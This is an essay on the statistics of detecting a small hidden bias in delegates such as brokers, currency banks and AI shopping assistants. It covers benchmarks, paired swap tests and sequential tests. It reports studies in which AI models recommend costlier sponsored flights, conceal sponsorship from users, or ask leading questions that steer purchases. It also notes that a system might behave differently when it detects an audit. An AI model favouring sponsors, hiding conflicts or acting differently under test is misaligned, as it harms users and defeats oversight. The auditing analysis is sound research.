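Rivals are a good benchmark only as far as they are loyal themselves. The competing brokers took payments too, at a lower rate. Suppose a trading firm had $1 to share on an order. With the splits in the SEC's account, a typical competitor would have left the customer 80 cents and Robinhood would have left 20 cents. Comparing the two brokers would reveal the 60-cent difference but not the 20 cents that the competitor kept. Such a comparison cannot detect a bias that every delegate in an industry shares. AI models may pose the same problem, since all three main models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured the top row of the page.

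Robinhood's internal checks had a worse form of this flaw. In 2017 it developed software that sent each order to the trading firm with the best recent record of price improvement on that stock. But the software chose only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's payment rates, and Robinhood stopped using one that would no longer pay them. A committee met at least monthly to monitor the prices customers got, but it did not consider how those prices compared with other brokers' prices until October 2018. When staff compared them thoroughly, they found that Robinhood lagged other brokers by a wide margin "no matter how we cut the data".

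Differences between customers can also distort this kind of comparison. A broker whose customers place large orders in obscure shares will get worse prices than one whose customers buy ten shares of Apple, even if both brokers are loyal. In its settlement, the SEC required Robinhood to have a consultant check that future comparisons accounted for the type and price of the security and the type and size of the order.

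### The range of market prices

If what the delegate trades has public prices all day, the client may not need a rival delegate for comparison. Bank of New York Mellon held assets for pension funds and other clients and exchanged currency for them under standing instructions. According to the SEC (2016), it told them they would get "best rates" and that the service was "free of charge".

The authorities accused the bank of giving clients rates at or near the worst of the trading day, getting better rates for itself and keeping the difference. New York alleged in its lawsuit that the bank gained $2 billion over ten years, according to a Reuters report in Fortune. The federal complaint alleged that clients lost hundreds of millions of dollars between 2000 and 2011. In 2015 the bank agreed to pay $714 million and, the authorities said, accepted responsibility for its conduct.

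A handful of trades could have exposed rates this bad. A client who knows the highest and lowest rates at which banks dealt with each other that day can score each trade from 0, for the best rate, to 1, for the worst. If a loyal bank trades at times unrelated to the rate, its scores will spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, and any one trade has about a 10% chance of falling in the worst tenth of the range. The chance that trades on three different days all fall there is about one in 1,000. For five, it is about one in 100,000. The even spread is only an approximation, but if the chance for each trade were 20%, all five would still fall there only about once in 3,000 times.

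The sample-size formula gives a similar answer. Evenly spread scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If a tilted bank's scores average 0.95, d is about 1.6, and the formula, 6.18/d², gives between two and three trades. A bank that tilted less, with scores averaging 0.6, would take about 50 trades to catch.

If the client also knew when each trade took place, they could compare its rate with the market rate at that minute, so the day's ups and downs would no longer count as noise. Even one poorly priced trade might then be hard to explain as chance.

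In its order against the bank, the SEC found that clients' trade confirmations and monthly reports gave the date and rate of each transaction, but not the time or how the bank had set the rate. Because every rate was within the day's range, any single trade could look like an honest trade made at a bad time.

With the dates and rates, a client could still have run the test on scores by getting the daily highs and lows from another source. The client would have had to assume when a loyal bank would trade, since even a loyal bank might have an uneven spread of scores if it always traded at the same hour. The client would also have needed a reason to check a service that the bank called free. The investigation began with a whistleblower's complaint in 2009, according to CBS News' *BNY Mellon settles currency transaction lawsuits*. The settlement in the Department of Justice's *United States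 and Bank of New York Mellon Corporation Enter Into Partial* (2012) required the bank to disclose how it priced these trades and make some pricing data available.

This benchmark works for currency because euros are interchangeable. A shopping assistant's user could likewise compare the price paid for a kettle with that day's prices for the same kettle at other shops, but a second-hand sofa has no identical match to compare. The client must also be entitled to the market rate. If a bank openly charges 0.1% for its service, a loyal bank's rates will be 0.1% worse than the market's, so the benchmark must be adjusted by that amount.

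### A rule about affiliation

A user can also check, without knowing a fair price, whether the delegate's choices depend on who profits from them. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt proposes a formal rule for online platforms that sell their own products alongside other companies'. EU law bars platforms it designates as gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar third-party products.

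The hard part is deciding what "similar" means. Suppose a platform's product and a rival's have the same price and reviews, but customers like the platform's better because it arrives more reliably. A rule requiring the platform to ignore who sells each product would give customers a worse ranking. Haupt instead allows affiliation to affect the ranking, but only through the product's predicted value to the customer.

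To state this formally, let A indicate whether an offer is the platform's own and R be the position that the platform gives it. Let Y′ be the platform's predictions of how customers would respond to the offer in each possible position, and C the competing offers. The main condition is

A ⊥ R | Y′, C

Once we know the predictions and the competing offers, knowing who sells the product doesn't help us predict its position. Two offers with the same predicted value and the same competition must have the same chance of the top spot.

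The predictions must also be *calibrated*, meaning that on average they match how customers would respond if the platform put the offer in that position. Otherwise the platform could satisfy the main condition by overstating the value of its own products.

Haupt applies the same rule to AI assistants. R becomes the assistant's proposed solution, including which merchants it considers, and Y′ becomes the predicted benefit to the user. The rule could supply a benchmark for how often an assistant picks affiliated offers. If an affiliated and an unaffiliated offer have equal predicted value, and a loyal assistant has no other reason to prefer either, it should pick the affiliated one half the time. A test could then detect a 60% share of affiliated picks in 155 such choices without anyone estimating a fair price.

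However, the predictions become the benchmark, so errors in them can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. If they overstate the value of affiliated offers, an assistant can split its choices evenly between affiliated and other offers and still cost the user money. If they understate it, an assistant that has more accurate estimates will look biased towards affiliated offers. Haupt would prefer platforms to calibrate their predictions by randomising the ranking for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%.

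Affiliation can also influence the ranking indirectly. A platform could ignore who sells a product but favour anything that it ships itself, which would often have the same effect. Haupt's solution is to measure how closely each feature is associated with affiliation and keep the most closely associated ones out of the ranking rule. These features can still inform the predictions, because fast shipping may be a real benefit.

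To check this, an auditor would need the ranking policy and predictions as they were at each decision, the features the ranking used directly, each offer's affiliation and the customers' responses. An individual user has almost none of this information.

For shopping platforms, Haupt measures value by what customers do, such as clicking or buying. This is a weakness when the seller is persuasive. An assistant like the one in the sponsored-book experiment brings in extra sales of sponsored books. A platform could predict those sales correctly, rank the books accordingly and satisfy the rule for its ranking, even if the books were no better for the buyers. Measuring the benefit to buyers would avoid this, but it is much harder than counting purchases.

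The protocol also relies partly on a platform reporting that a statistical test has failed to reject its declared ranking policy. Such a report is useful only if the platform also gives the test's power to detect a bias large enough to matter.

### When no record is long enough

Sometimes a loyal delegate and a tilted one leave the same records, so any test of those records will flag both equally often. Suppose the user has a list of what the assistant paid for coffee machines but doesn't know their fair price. If the fair price is $40 and the assistant overpays by 50 cents, the payments are the same as if the fair price were $40.50 and the assistant were loyal.

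Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result and illustrate it with simulations. In their study, the biased party is a human user rather than a delegate, and an AI system tries to detect the bias from the user's choices.

Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A biased user mistakes successes for failures, or failures for successes, with fixed probabilities. For example, if a user mistakes one success in five for a failure, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 40% of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true success rates cannot tell the two users apart.

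Biechy and colleagues tried to distinguish such users with two standard classification methods and an estimate of the best possible rule. They used 10,000 histories of each type and tested lengths from 25 to 800 choices. Accuracy was about 50% at every length, no better than chance. An observer who also saw the results of the choices could separate the two types. The simulation is more a check on the theorem than independent evidence, because the researchers built the two types to behave identically.

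The theorem covers only biases with fixed probabilities. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal a bias that depends on what the user already believes, such as confirmation bias. In their simulations, an observer could expose such a bias by making a chosen option fail repeatedly, and the two types of user separated almost completely within 16 to 27 rounds. This method would not work on the user who overlooks one success in five, because that user perceives every failure correctly.

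This result is an analogy for delegates, not direct evidence about them. It applies to the extent that a tilt and a difference in circumstances, such as a higher fair price, would change the record in the same way. When they would, the user has to learn about the circumstances from a source other than the record.

A bias can also enter before the choice that the user records. If an assistant asks a leading question that gets the user to choose a more expensive kettle, it can then buy that kettle at its fair price, and the purchase won't appear in the user's list of overpayments.

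In a headphone example in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, an assistant asks two simulated users whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both answer comfort. The question leaves out one of the two attributes on which the products differ, and the users disagree about that attribute. A recommender picks the same headphones for both. On the study's scale of value, these headphones score 0.801 for one user, compared with 0.530 for the alternative, but only 0.525 for the other, compared with 0.760. The products, question, answer and recommendation are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from these alone which user got the worse product.

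The study then tested 40 cases in which one AI model asked the question and a separate recommender made the choice without knowing which product had a sponsor. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the first model was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. This left 12 of the simulated users worse off and none better off. An AI judge examined 20 of these recommendations and found them all consistent with the users' answers, although five were clearly worse than the alternative.

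A check of the recommender for favouritism would miss this tilt, because the recommender reacts only to the user's answer. A check that included the questions would be more likely to find it. The same judge judged that none of the 20 questions covered the main trade-off.

The users were artificial, with preferences the researcher had invented, and the model asked the harmful questions in response to an explicit instruction. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the model to stay helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. The study therefore shows that an assistant's questions can harm users, but not that real shopping assistants ask such questions. The researcher could measure the harm only because he had set each user's preferences in advance. An auditor of a real assistant would have to estimate those preferences, or compare the assistant's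 questions with neutral ones put to similar users.

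## Reducing the noise with controlled tests

A test needs 6.18 × σ²/δ² decisions, so halving the noise (σ) reduces that number as much as doubling the tilt (δ) would. If the costs of the assistant's purchases had a standard deviation of $10 instead of $20, the user could detect a 50-cent tilt with about 2,500 purchases instead of 9,900. The user can't change the tilt, but can reduce the noise by predicting some of it or by running an experiment in which most of it cancels out.

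### Predicting part of the noise

Some of the variation in costs has visible causes. Heavy items cost more to deliver, prices rise before holidays, and a user who needs something tomorrow can't wait for a sale. The user can estimate these effects with a regression, predict how much each purchase should cost, and subtract the prediction before running the test. Statisticians call this *covariate adjustment*. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance, the variance that remains is (1 − R²)σ², and the formula becomes

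n = 6.18 × (1 − R²) / d²

| Share of variance explained | Remaining standard deviation | Purchases needed for a 50-cent tilt | Time at 300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | 9,900 | 33 years |
| 50% | $14.14 | 4,900 | 16 years |
| 75% | $10.00 | 2,500 | 8 years |
| 90% | $6.32 | 990 | 3 years 4 months |
| 99% | $2.00 | 99 | 4 months |

Predictions have to be very good before they help one user much. Explaining half the variance still leaves 16 years of purchases.

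Covariate adjustment can also hide the tilt. If the user fits the regression to the suspect assistant's own purchases, the average prediction will equal the average cost, overcharge included. The user has to fit it to purchases by a loyal assistant instead, or run an experiment with two groups of purchases and use the same regression for both.

The user should also adjust only for things that the assistant did not choose, such as the item, the date and the delivery address. If the assistant favours a seller that charges 50 cents more than others, a regression that includes the seller will attribute the extra 50 cents to the seller instead of to the assistant's choice.

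### Running the same request twice

An experiment can cancel noise that nobody can predict. Correspondence studies of discrimination use pairs of applications that differ only in one randomly assigned trait, so a consistent difference in the responses must come from that trait. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) applies the same logic to AI models that recommend hotels.

A tester can check a shopping assistant for bias by sending it the same request twice and swapping only the sellers' affiliations. Suppose the request is for a kettle and two are on offer, A and B. The assistant's instructions name A's seller as a commercial partner in one run and B's seller in the other. A loyal assistant has no reason to change its choice, so the tester doesn't need to estimate the fair price. If A is the better kettle, that advantage is the same in both runs and cancels out when the tester compares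 them.

Now suppose the assistant diverts one purchase in 100 to its partner, at an extra cost of $50. The tilt still averages 50 cents per purchase, as before. If a loyal assistant would choose A half the time over many different requests, this one chooses A 51% of the time when A's seller is the partner and 49% when B's is. The tester has to detect that difference of two percentage points.

With two independent groups of requests, each choice has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the groups has a variance of 0.5/n. The number of runs needed in each group is

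n = 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 7,700

With pairs, the tester looks at whether the choice changed. Suppose the assistant makes the same choice in 94% of pairs, switches towards the partner in 4%, and switches away from the partner in 2%. The difference is still two points, but each pair has a variance of only 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596, so

n = 6.18 × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 920

The paired test therefore takes 1,840 runs in total, compared with 15,400 for the independent groups. All the evidence comes from the pairs in which the choice changed, about 55 of the 920, and two thirds of these favour the partner. Testing them for bias is equivalent to testing a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, and the formula for coins, 1.55/ε² with ε = 1/6, gives a similar number, about 56 flips. This analysis of the disagreeing pairs is called McNemar's test.

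Pairing helps more when the assistant responds more consistently to the same request. Miller gives the general rule that when two AI models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's example puts the reduction at a third, which seems to be an arithmetic slip. Correcting it lowers the number of questions needed in that example from 969 to about 730. With no correlation, pairing does not reduce the variance. An assistant that chose between the kettles by tossing a coin would change its choice in half of all pairs, and the tester would need 7,700 pairs.

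Real assistants may be less consistent than the one in the example. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real users' requests for product recommendations to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. They recorded whether each answer called some product the best. Depending on the system, one of the three answers differed from the other two on this point for 27% to 40% of requests. When one answer in three differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so a random pair of answers disagreed 18% to 27% of the time even with nothing swapped. If choices of product vary as much, detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 2,800 to 4,200 pairs.

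The tester can reduce this randomness by running each version of a request several times and averaging the results. If the assistant answers without reasoning first, a tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can read off its chance of choosing each kettle, as Miller suggests for multiple-choice tests. The tester could then see a change from 49% to 51% in a single pair.

Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because this changes the behaviour under study. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so an assistant that normally picks the partner's kettle 51% of the time could pick it every time.

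A swap test for bias towards a partner brand should swap which brand is the partner. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) instead proposes asking a model to "Compare Brand A with Brand B" and then to compare B with A. This controls for the order of the names, but a model may favour A both times because A is better, so the auditor also has to account for factual differences between the brands. Swapping the affiliations avoids that problem, but the tester must be able to control the information the assistant has about its partners. A developer or an auditor with access can do this, but an ordinary user usually can't and may not know who the partners are.

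### Experiments on shopping assistants

Many published tests randomise several features of each offer at once, then estimate their separate effects. Allouah and colleagues did this with their mock shop, ACES. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, each showing eight products in random positions. They varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Their analysis covers between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model and adjusts for each product's initial appeal.

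The "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product. It lowered a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" tag raised the same 10% chance to between 19.9% and 42.6%. Since the tags were assigned at random, differences in quality can't explain these effects. But nobody had given the models a reason to serve the sponsors, so the experiment can't show what they would do with a conflict of interest.

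The same data can be used to express the effects in money. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash it offset a price increase of about 17%. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures such price equivalents more directly. It pairs products with the same price, ratings and specifications, adds a marketing message to one, and widens the price gap to find how large a gap the message can offset in the model's choice. This is useful because the tilt δ is also an amount of money, but the price equivalent and δ are not the same. A message that can offset a $3 price gap costs the user nothing when the promoted product is no more expensive, and only $1 when it is $1 more expensive.

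A mock shop is simpler than a real one. For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) built software that changes an existing website's pages before the AI model sees them. They varied prices, ratings, order and persuasive messages in more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models. The models' choices shifted much more than those of a human comparison group.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models, including leading ones from late 2025, an actual conflict of interest. They told each model to act as a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to favour these airlines but did not require it. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one from another airline. They drew the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's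 opinion of particular airlines would not affect the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user (well-off or disadvantaged).

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Because sponsors were chosen at random, an assistant that described flights on their merits should have presented the sponsored alternative as better at most half the time. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the alternative, it presented it as better about 95% of the time.

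Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. Their first attempt, which followed the published description, went wrong in three ways:

- They used another AI model as a judge to classify the replies, and limited the length of its output. The judge used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
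- Some models put their answers in a different data field from the one the software read, so the software saved blank replies.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and concluded that the models had told the user. The rate at which they concealed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

After Maier and colleagues fixed these errors, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. That supports the finding that models favour sponsors when encouraged to, although only three of the 12 models did so more than half the time. The closest numerical match Maier and colleagues report, between their regression intercept of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and Wu and colleagues' 0.86, is weaker than it looks. The 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while Wu and colleagues' intercepts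 all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities already.

The measured rate also depended on the judge. On the same 1,000 replies, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. More trials don't shrink this kind of error, so it would hide a two-point tilt in any comparison with a fixed benchmark. A swap test is less vulnerable, because if a judge overcounts sponsored choices equally in both versions, the difference between them stays roughly the same.

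### What size of tilt these tests could find

Most of these experiments could reliably detect only large effects. The table shows the smallest difference that a one-sided test would detect 80% of the time in each study, calculated from the study's sample sizes or standard errors.

| Comparison | Sample | Smallest difference detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues: "Sponsored" tag or none, for a product chosen 10% of the time | 3,756–3,953 choices per model | 1.5 points |
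| Salvi and colleagues: search page against a 20% chance rate | 402 people | 5 points |
| Maier and colleagues: 1% or 20% commission | 400 trials each | 6.5 points |
| Salvi and colleagues: any two groups | about 400 people each | 7–9 points |
| Wu and colleagues: well-off or disadvantaged users, for one model and reasoning setting | 100 trials each | 18 points |

Only ACES could reliably have found the two-point difference in the kettle example. If the same 50-cent tilt came from diverting one purchase in ten, the difference between the two versions of a request would be 20 points, and a comparison of any size in the table could detect it.

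The experiment by Salvi and colleagues covers both large and small effects. Because the researchers knew which books were sponsored, they would have needed fewer than ten people to distinguish the 61.2% rate under open persuasion from the 20% expected by chance, and about 30 people to distinguish the 40.7% rate under concealed persuasion. The participants were much worse at detecting the bias. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Scores averaged 17.9% with open persuasion and 9.5% with concealed persuasion.

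On the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly above 20% (p = 0.24). With about 400 people, the study had a one-in-three chance of detecting a true rate of 22.4%. It would have needed about 1,700 people for an 80% chance, so placing sponsored books at the top may still have had an effect.

The effect of labelling the sponsored books and warning people about them is similarly uncertain. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure seems insufficient. It clearly left a large effect in place, but their standard errors are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. Detecting a true fall of 5.7 points would have taken over 900 people in each group.

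Maier and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as "essentially indifferent" to the size of the commission. It recommended the sponsored flight in 64% of trials at a 1% commission and 63% at a 20% commission, averaged over four levels of user wealth. This rules out a strong response to commission size, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. Wu and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they reworded the instructions, but they tested the average across models, so opposite shifts in individual models could have cancelled out.

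The flight experiment would also miss a bias that appears only when the price difference is small, however many trials it ran. A loyal assistant should almost never recommend the expensive flight, so even 100 trials have an 80% chance of catching a model that does so 1.6% of the time. But in Maier and colleagues' version, which used the original prompts, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. A model that favoured sponsors only when doing so cost the user less than $100 would pass every trial. To find such a bias, a tester has to offer small price differences, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* does.

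Maier and colleagues also used a paired test, on a very large effect. They tested the user's message with and without an added line asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without this line, and in six pairs only with it. About ten pairs would have been enough to detect a difference this large. Telling the model to choose the cheapest flight without making a table worked almost as well, although the paper's title attributes the effect to the table.

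### Repeated runs of one request

The sample sizes above assume that every run is a separate piece of evidence. Repeating the same request shows how the assistant handles that request, but gives little evidence about how it handles others. For example, one collection in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) contains 3,750 records, from 250 questions put five times to each of three AI systems. Each system gave 1,250 answers, but to only 250 different questions.

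Miller's formulas give the reduction in variance from repeating each question. Suppose the answers are scored 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 varies across questions, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A third of the variance then comes from differences between questions and two thirds from randomness in the answers. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds. The 1,250 answers would have an *effective sample size* of about 540, meaning they carry as much information as single answers to 540 different questions.

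Questions that are related but not identical cause the same problem. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller compared the usual standard errors with *clustered* ones, which account for this correlation. On one such test the clustered standard error was three times as large, so the effective sample size was only about a ninth of the number of questions.

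A swap test that repeats a few requests many times can mislead, because the assistant may respond to affiliation differently from one request to another. Suppose a tester collects 920 pairs by running ten requests 92 times each, and the effect of affiliation varies between requests with a standard deviation of five points. If the average effect across all requests is zero, a test that treats the pairs as independent will flag the assistant about 23% of the time instead of 5%. A test that accounts for the clustering keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, but its power to detect a two-point difference falls from 80% to about 30%. Using 920 different requests, with one pair each, avoids both problems.

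Wu and colleagues' main experiment varied the user, the airlines and the prices, but always asked for a flight. A hundred trials are enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often a model recommends an expensive sponsored flight in that setting. They don't show how often it would recommend an expensive sponsored hotel. Maier and colleagues ran each condition with a single random seed and did not measure how much the results would change with another.

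### From the test to real use

A test can also miss bias in a part of the system it leaves out. The hotel study gives the model five hotels with randomly assigned reputations and asks it to recommend one. In a real booking service, another component first searches for hotels and chooses which ones the model sees. The study omits this step to isolate the model's choice, so it would not detect a service that removed cheaper hotels before the model saw them.

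Researchers often test models through an *API*, the connection that software developers use, because it gives them more control than the public website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each request to the website and then, within 0.3 seconds, to the API. The websites named in the two answers overlapped by only 12.0% on average for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is random, since answers also changed when the researchers repeated a request on the same site. Different sources don't prove different biases, but an auditor who found no bias through the API would still need to check the public version.

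Test results also depend on the instructions given to the model. Wu and colleagues wrote their own instruction to favour sponsors, so their results show what models do when a company gives them such an instruction. Testing the model alone can't show whether a particular company does so. A company could also change the instructions after an audit, or replace the model under the same name. Maier and colleagues suspect this happened with GPT-4o, which recommended sponsored flights less often in their tests than they had expected from the original results.

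*The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes that companies publish a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and the other components that affect its answers. An authorised auditor could then check that the system in use is the one that passed the test, without the company having to publish the instructions. A system with a matching fingerprint could still behave differently when it detects a test.

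## What one principal can learn from their own records

Most users can't run a swap test, because they don't control what the assistant knows about its partners. But they do have a list of past purchases, and with some work they can estimate what each item should have cost. They can't rely on noticing the bias as it happens, since most people in the sponsored-book experiment didn't notice it.

The table gives the chance that the usual one-sided test flags the assistant, for tilts of different sizes and records of different lengths.

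| Tilt per purchase | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| $2.00 | 53% | over 99% | over 99% |
| $1.00 | 22% | 86% | over 99% |
| $0.50 | 11% | 39% | 77% |
| $0.10 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even these figures are for a favourable case, because people buy things often.

### Lifetimes of decisions

If a person makes n decisions of one kind in a lifetime, the smallest bias they could detect with 80% power is 2.487 × σ/√n. In the table below, the noise (σ) for home sales comes from Levitt and Syverson's standard error. The other figures, apart from the $20, are rough assumptions.

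| Decision | Number in a lifetime | Noise per decision | Smallest detectable tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a home | 3 | 17% of the price | 24% of the price |
| Buying a car | 10 | $1,500 | $1,180 |
| A year with an investment adviser | 40 | 5 percentage points of return | 2 points a year |
| Renewing an insurance policy | 50 | $100 | $35 |
| Everyday purchases | 15,000 | $20 | $0.41 |

Someone who sells three homes could catch an agent who cost them a quarter of the price, but would have little chance of catching one who cost them the 3.7% that Levitt and Syverson found.

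The adviser row is probably the most worrying. A tilt of one percentage point a year leaves the client with roughly a third less money after 40 years, but the client would need about 155 years of returns to detect it. That estimate assumes the client compares the adviser with a suitable index and that returns differ from the index by five percentage points in a typical year. A client whose adviser only trades index funds would face much less noise, so they could detect a much smaller tilt.

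The last row is optimistic because it assumes the user keeps the same assistant for 50 years. If the developer replaces the model every year, a lifetime record shows the average tilt of 50 models, and a biased model used for only one year is hard to detect.

An organisation is also a single principal, but it can detect smaller biases than an individual can because its records cover more decisions. A firm that places 10,000 similar orders a year, for example, can detect a 50-cent bias within about a year.

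### Reading a year with no shortfall

Even if the user has paid exactly the fair price on average by the end of the first year, the record doesn't support the conclusion that the assistant is loyal.

The standard error for 300 purchases is $1.15, so an assistant with a tilt of $1.90 per purchase would produce an average of zero or better 5% of the time. This makes $1.90 the upper 95% confidence limit. The user can reasonably exclude larger tilts, which would have cost more than $570 over the year, but not smaller ones, such as 50 cents.

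A third of assistants with a 50-cent tilt average at or below the fair price in their first year. A tilted assistant is 0.91 times as likely as a loyal one to produce a record that averages exactly zero difference from the fair price. A user who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a tilt should therefore lower that to about 48%.

The limit depends on the result. If the user had saved $1 per purchase on average, the limit would be 90 cents. If they had overpaid by $1, which is not significant, it would be $2.90. In both cases the user could truthfully say they found no significant evidence of a tilt, so the limit is more useful to report.

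Ten years with an average of zero would bring the limit down to 60 cents, and about 4,300 purchases (14 years) would bring it to 50 cents. But a loyal assistant averages zero or better only half the time, so it would have only an even chance of passing after 4,300 purchases. For an 80% chance, the user needs 9,900 purchases, the same number needed to catch an assistant that does have a 50-cent tilt.

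### Reading a significant result

The first year's result is significant only if the user overpaid by at least $1.90 on average. If the true tilt is 50 cents, any significant estimate is therefore at least 3.8 times the true tilt. The average significant estimate would be $2.46, nearly five times the true tilt.

This exaggeration, often called the *winner's curse*, comes from selection. With a tilt this small, the record reaches the cut-off only when bad luck adds to the tilt, so significant results come from unlucky years. A user who demanded compensation based on one such result would claim at least $570 for a year in which the tilt cost them $150. The problem mostly disappears when the test has enough power. After 9,900 purchases, the cut-off is 33 cents and significant results average 57 cents.

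A result that is significant at the 5% level is also weaker evidence of any tilt than it may sound. A record that just reaches $1.90 is only 1.9 times as likely under a 50-cent tilt as under loyalty. Even a $1.90 tilt, which fits this record best, makes it only 3.9 times as likely as loyalty does. If one assistant in ten has a 50-cent tilt and the rest are loyal, the probability that the assistant behind this record has the tilt is about 17%.

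The user can get an unbiased estimate by starting a new record that excludes the first year. Nobody has selected the second year for being bad, so its average is not exaggerated. But that average is as noisy as the first year's, so a test of the second year alone would again have 11% power.

### Checking more than once

So far we have assumed that the user runs the test once, at the end of a period chosen in advance. Few people would wait 33 years before checking. A user who checks every month and stops at the first significant result is more likely to flag a loyal assistant by chance, because each check can produce a false positive.

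Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago because they check results during a trial, so that they can end it early if a drug clearly works. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that made the problem clear to doctors. McPherson showed that ten tests of accumulating data, each at the 5% level, produce a false alarm nearly 20% of the time. Testing each time at 1.07% brings the total back to 5%, but the researchers have to plan the number of tests beforehand. Website designers later made the same mistake with data that arrived faster. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller) gives an example in which testing after every observation raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 26.1%.

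With no limit on the number of checks, the rate of false accusations goes to 100%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to avoid ordinary P values in open-ended audits. A loyal assistant's average settles towards zero, but the cut-off also shrinks towards zero, so the test depends on the average measured in standard errors, which never settles. When the record has grown tenfold, the old purchases make up only a tenth of it, and the correlation between the old and new values of this measure is about 0.3. Each tenfold growth therefore brings a nearly independent chance of crossing the cut-off by luck, and there are infinitely many such chances. One person's record won't grow tenfold very often, so the guarantee of an eventual false accusation matters more for automated monitoring than for a household.

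### Wald's sequential test

A user can check the record after every purchase if the test allows for repeated checks from the start. Wald (1945) introduced the standard method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each purchase, the user updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole record if the assistant has a 50-cent tilt divided by its probability if the assistant is loyal. The user flags the assistant if the ratio gets high enough, clears it if the ratio gets low enough, and otherwise continues to the next purchase.

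*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives Wald's approximate limits as (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the false alarm rate and β is the chance of missing the tilt. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the user flags the assistant when the likelihood ratio reaches 16 and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.21.

These limits are easier to picture in dollars. Let S be the total overpayment so far. After n purchases, the user

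- flags the assistant if S is above $2,218 + $0.25 × n
- clears it if S is below −$1,246 + $0.25 × n.

Both lines rise by 25 cents per purchase, half the tilt. If the assistant is tilted, S rises by an average of 50 cents per purchase and approaches the upper line. If it is loyal, S stays around zero and the lower line rises toward it. In both cases, the gap between S and the line shrinks by an average of 25 cents per purchase.

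The average length of the test follows from *Wald's identity*, which *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves. It states that the average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of steps times the average size of a step. Measure S from a line that starts at zero and rises by 25 cents per purchase. A tilted assistant finishes $2,218 above this line 80% of the time and $1,246 below it 20% of the time, which averages about $1,525. At 25 cents per purchase, that takes

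1,525 / 0.25 ≈ 6,100 purchases, or 3.8/d²

A loyal assistant finishes $2,218 above the line 5% of the time and $1,246 below it 95% of the time, so on average it finishes $1,073 below the line. It takes about 4,300 purchases to finish, or 2.7/d². The fixed test needs 6.18/d² purchases in both cases.

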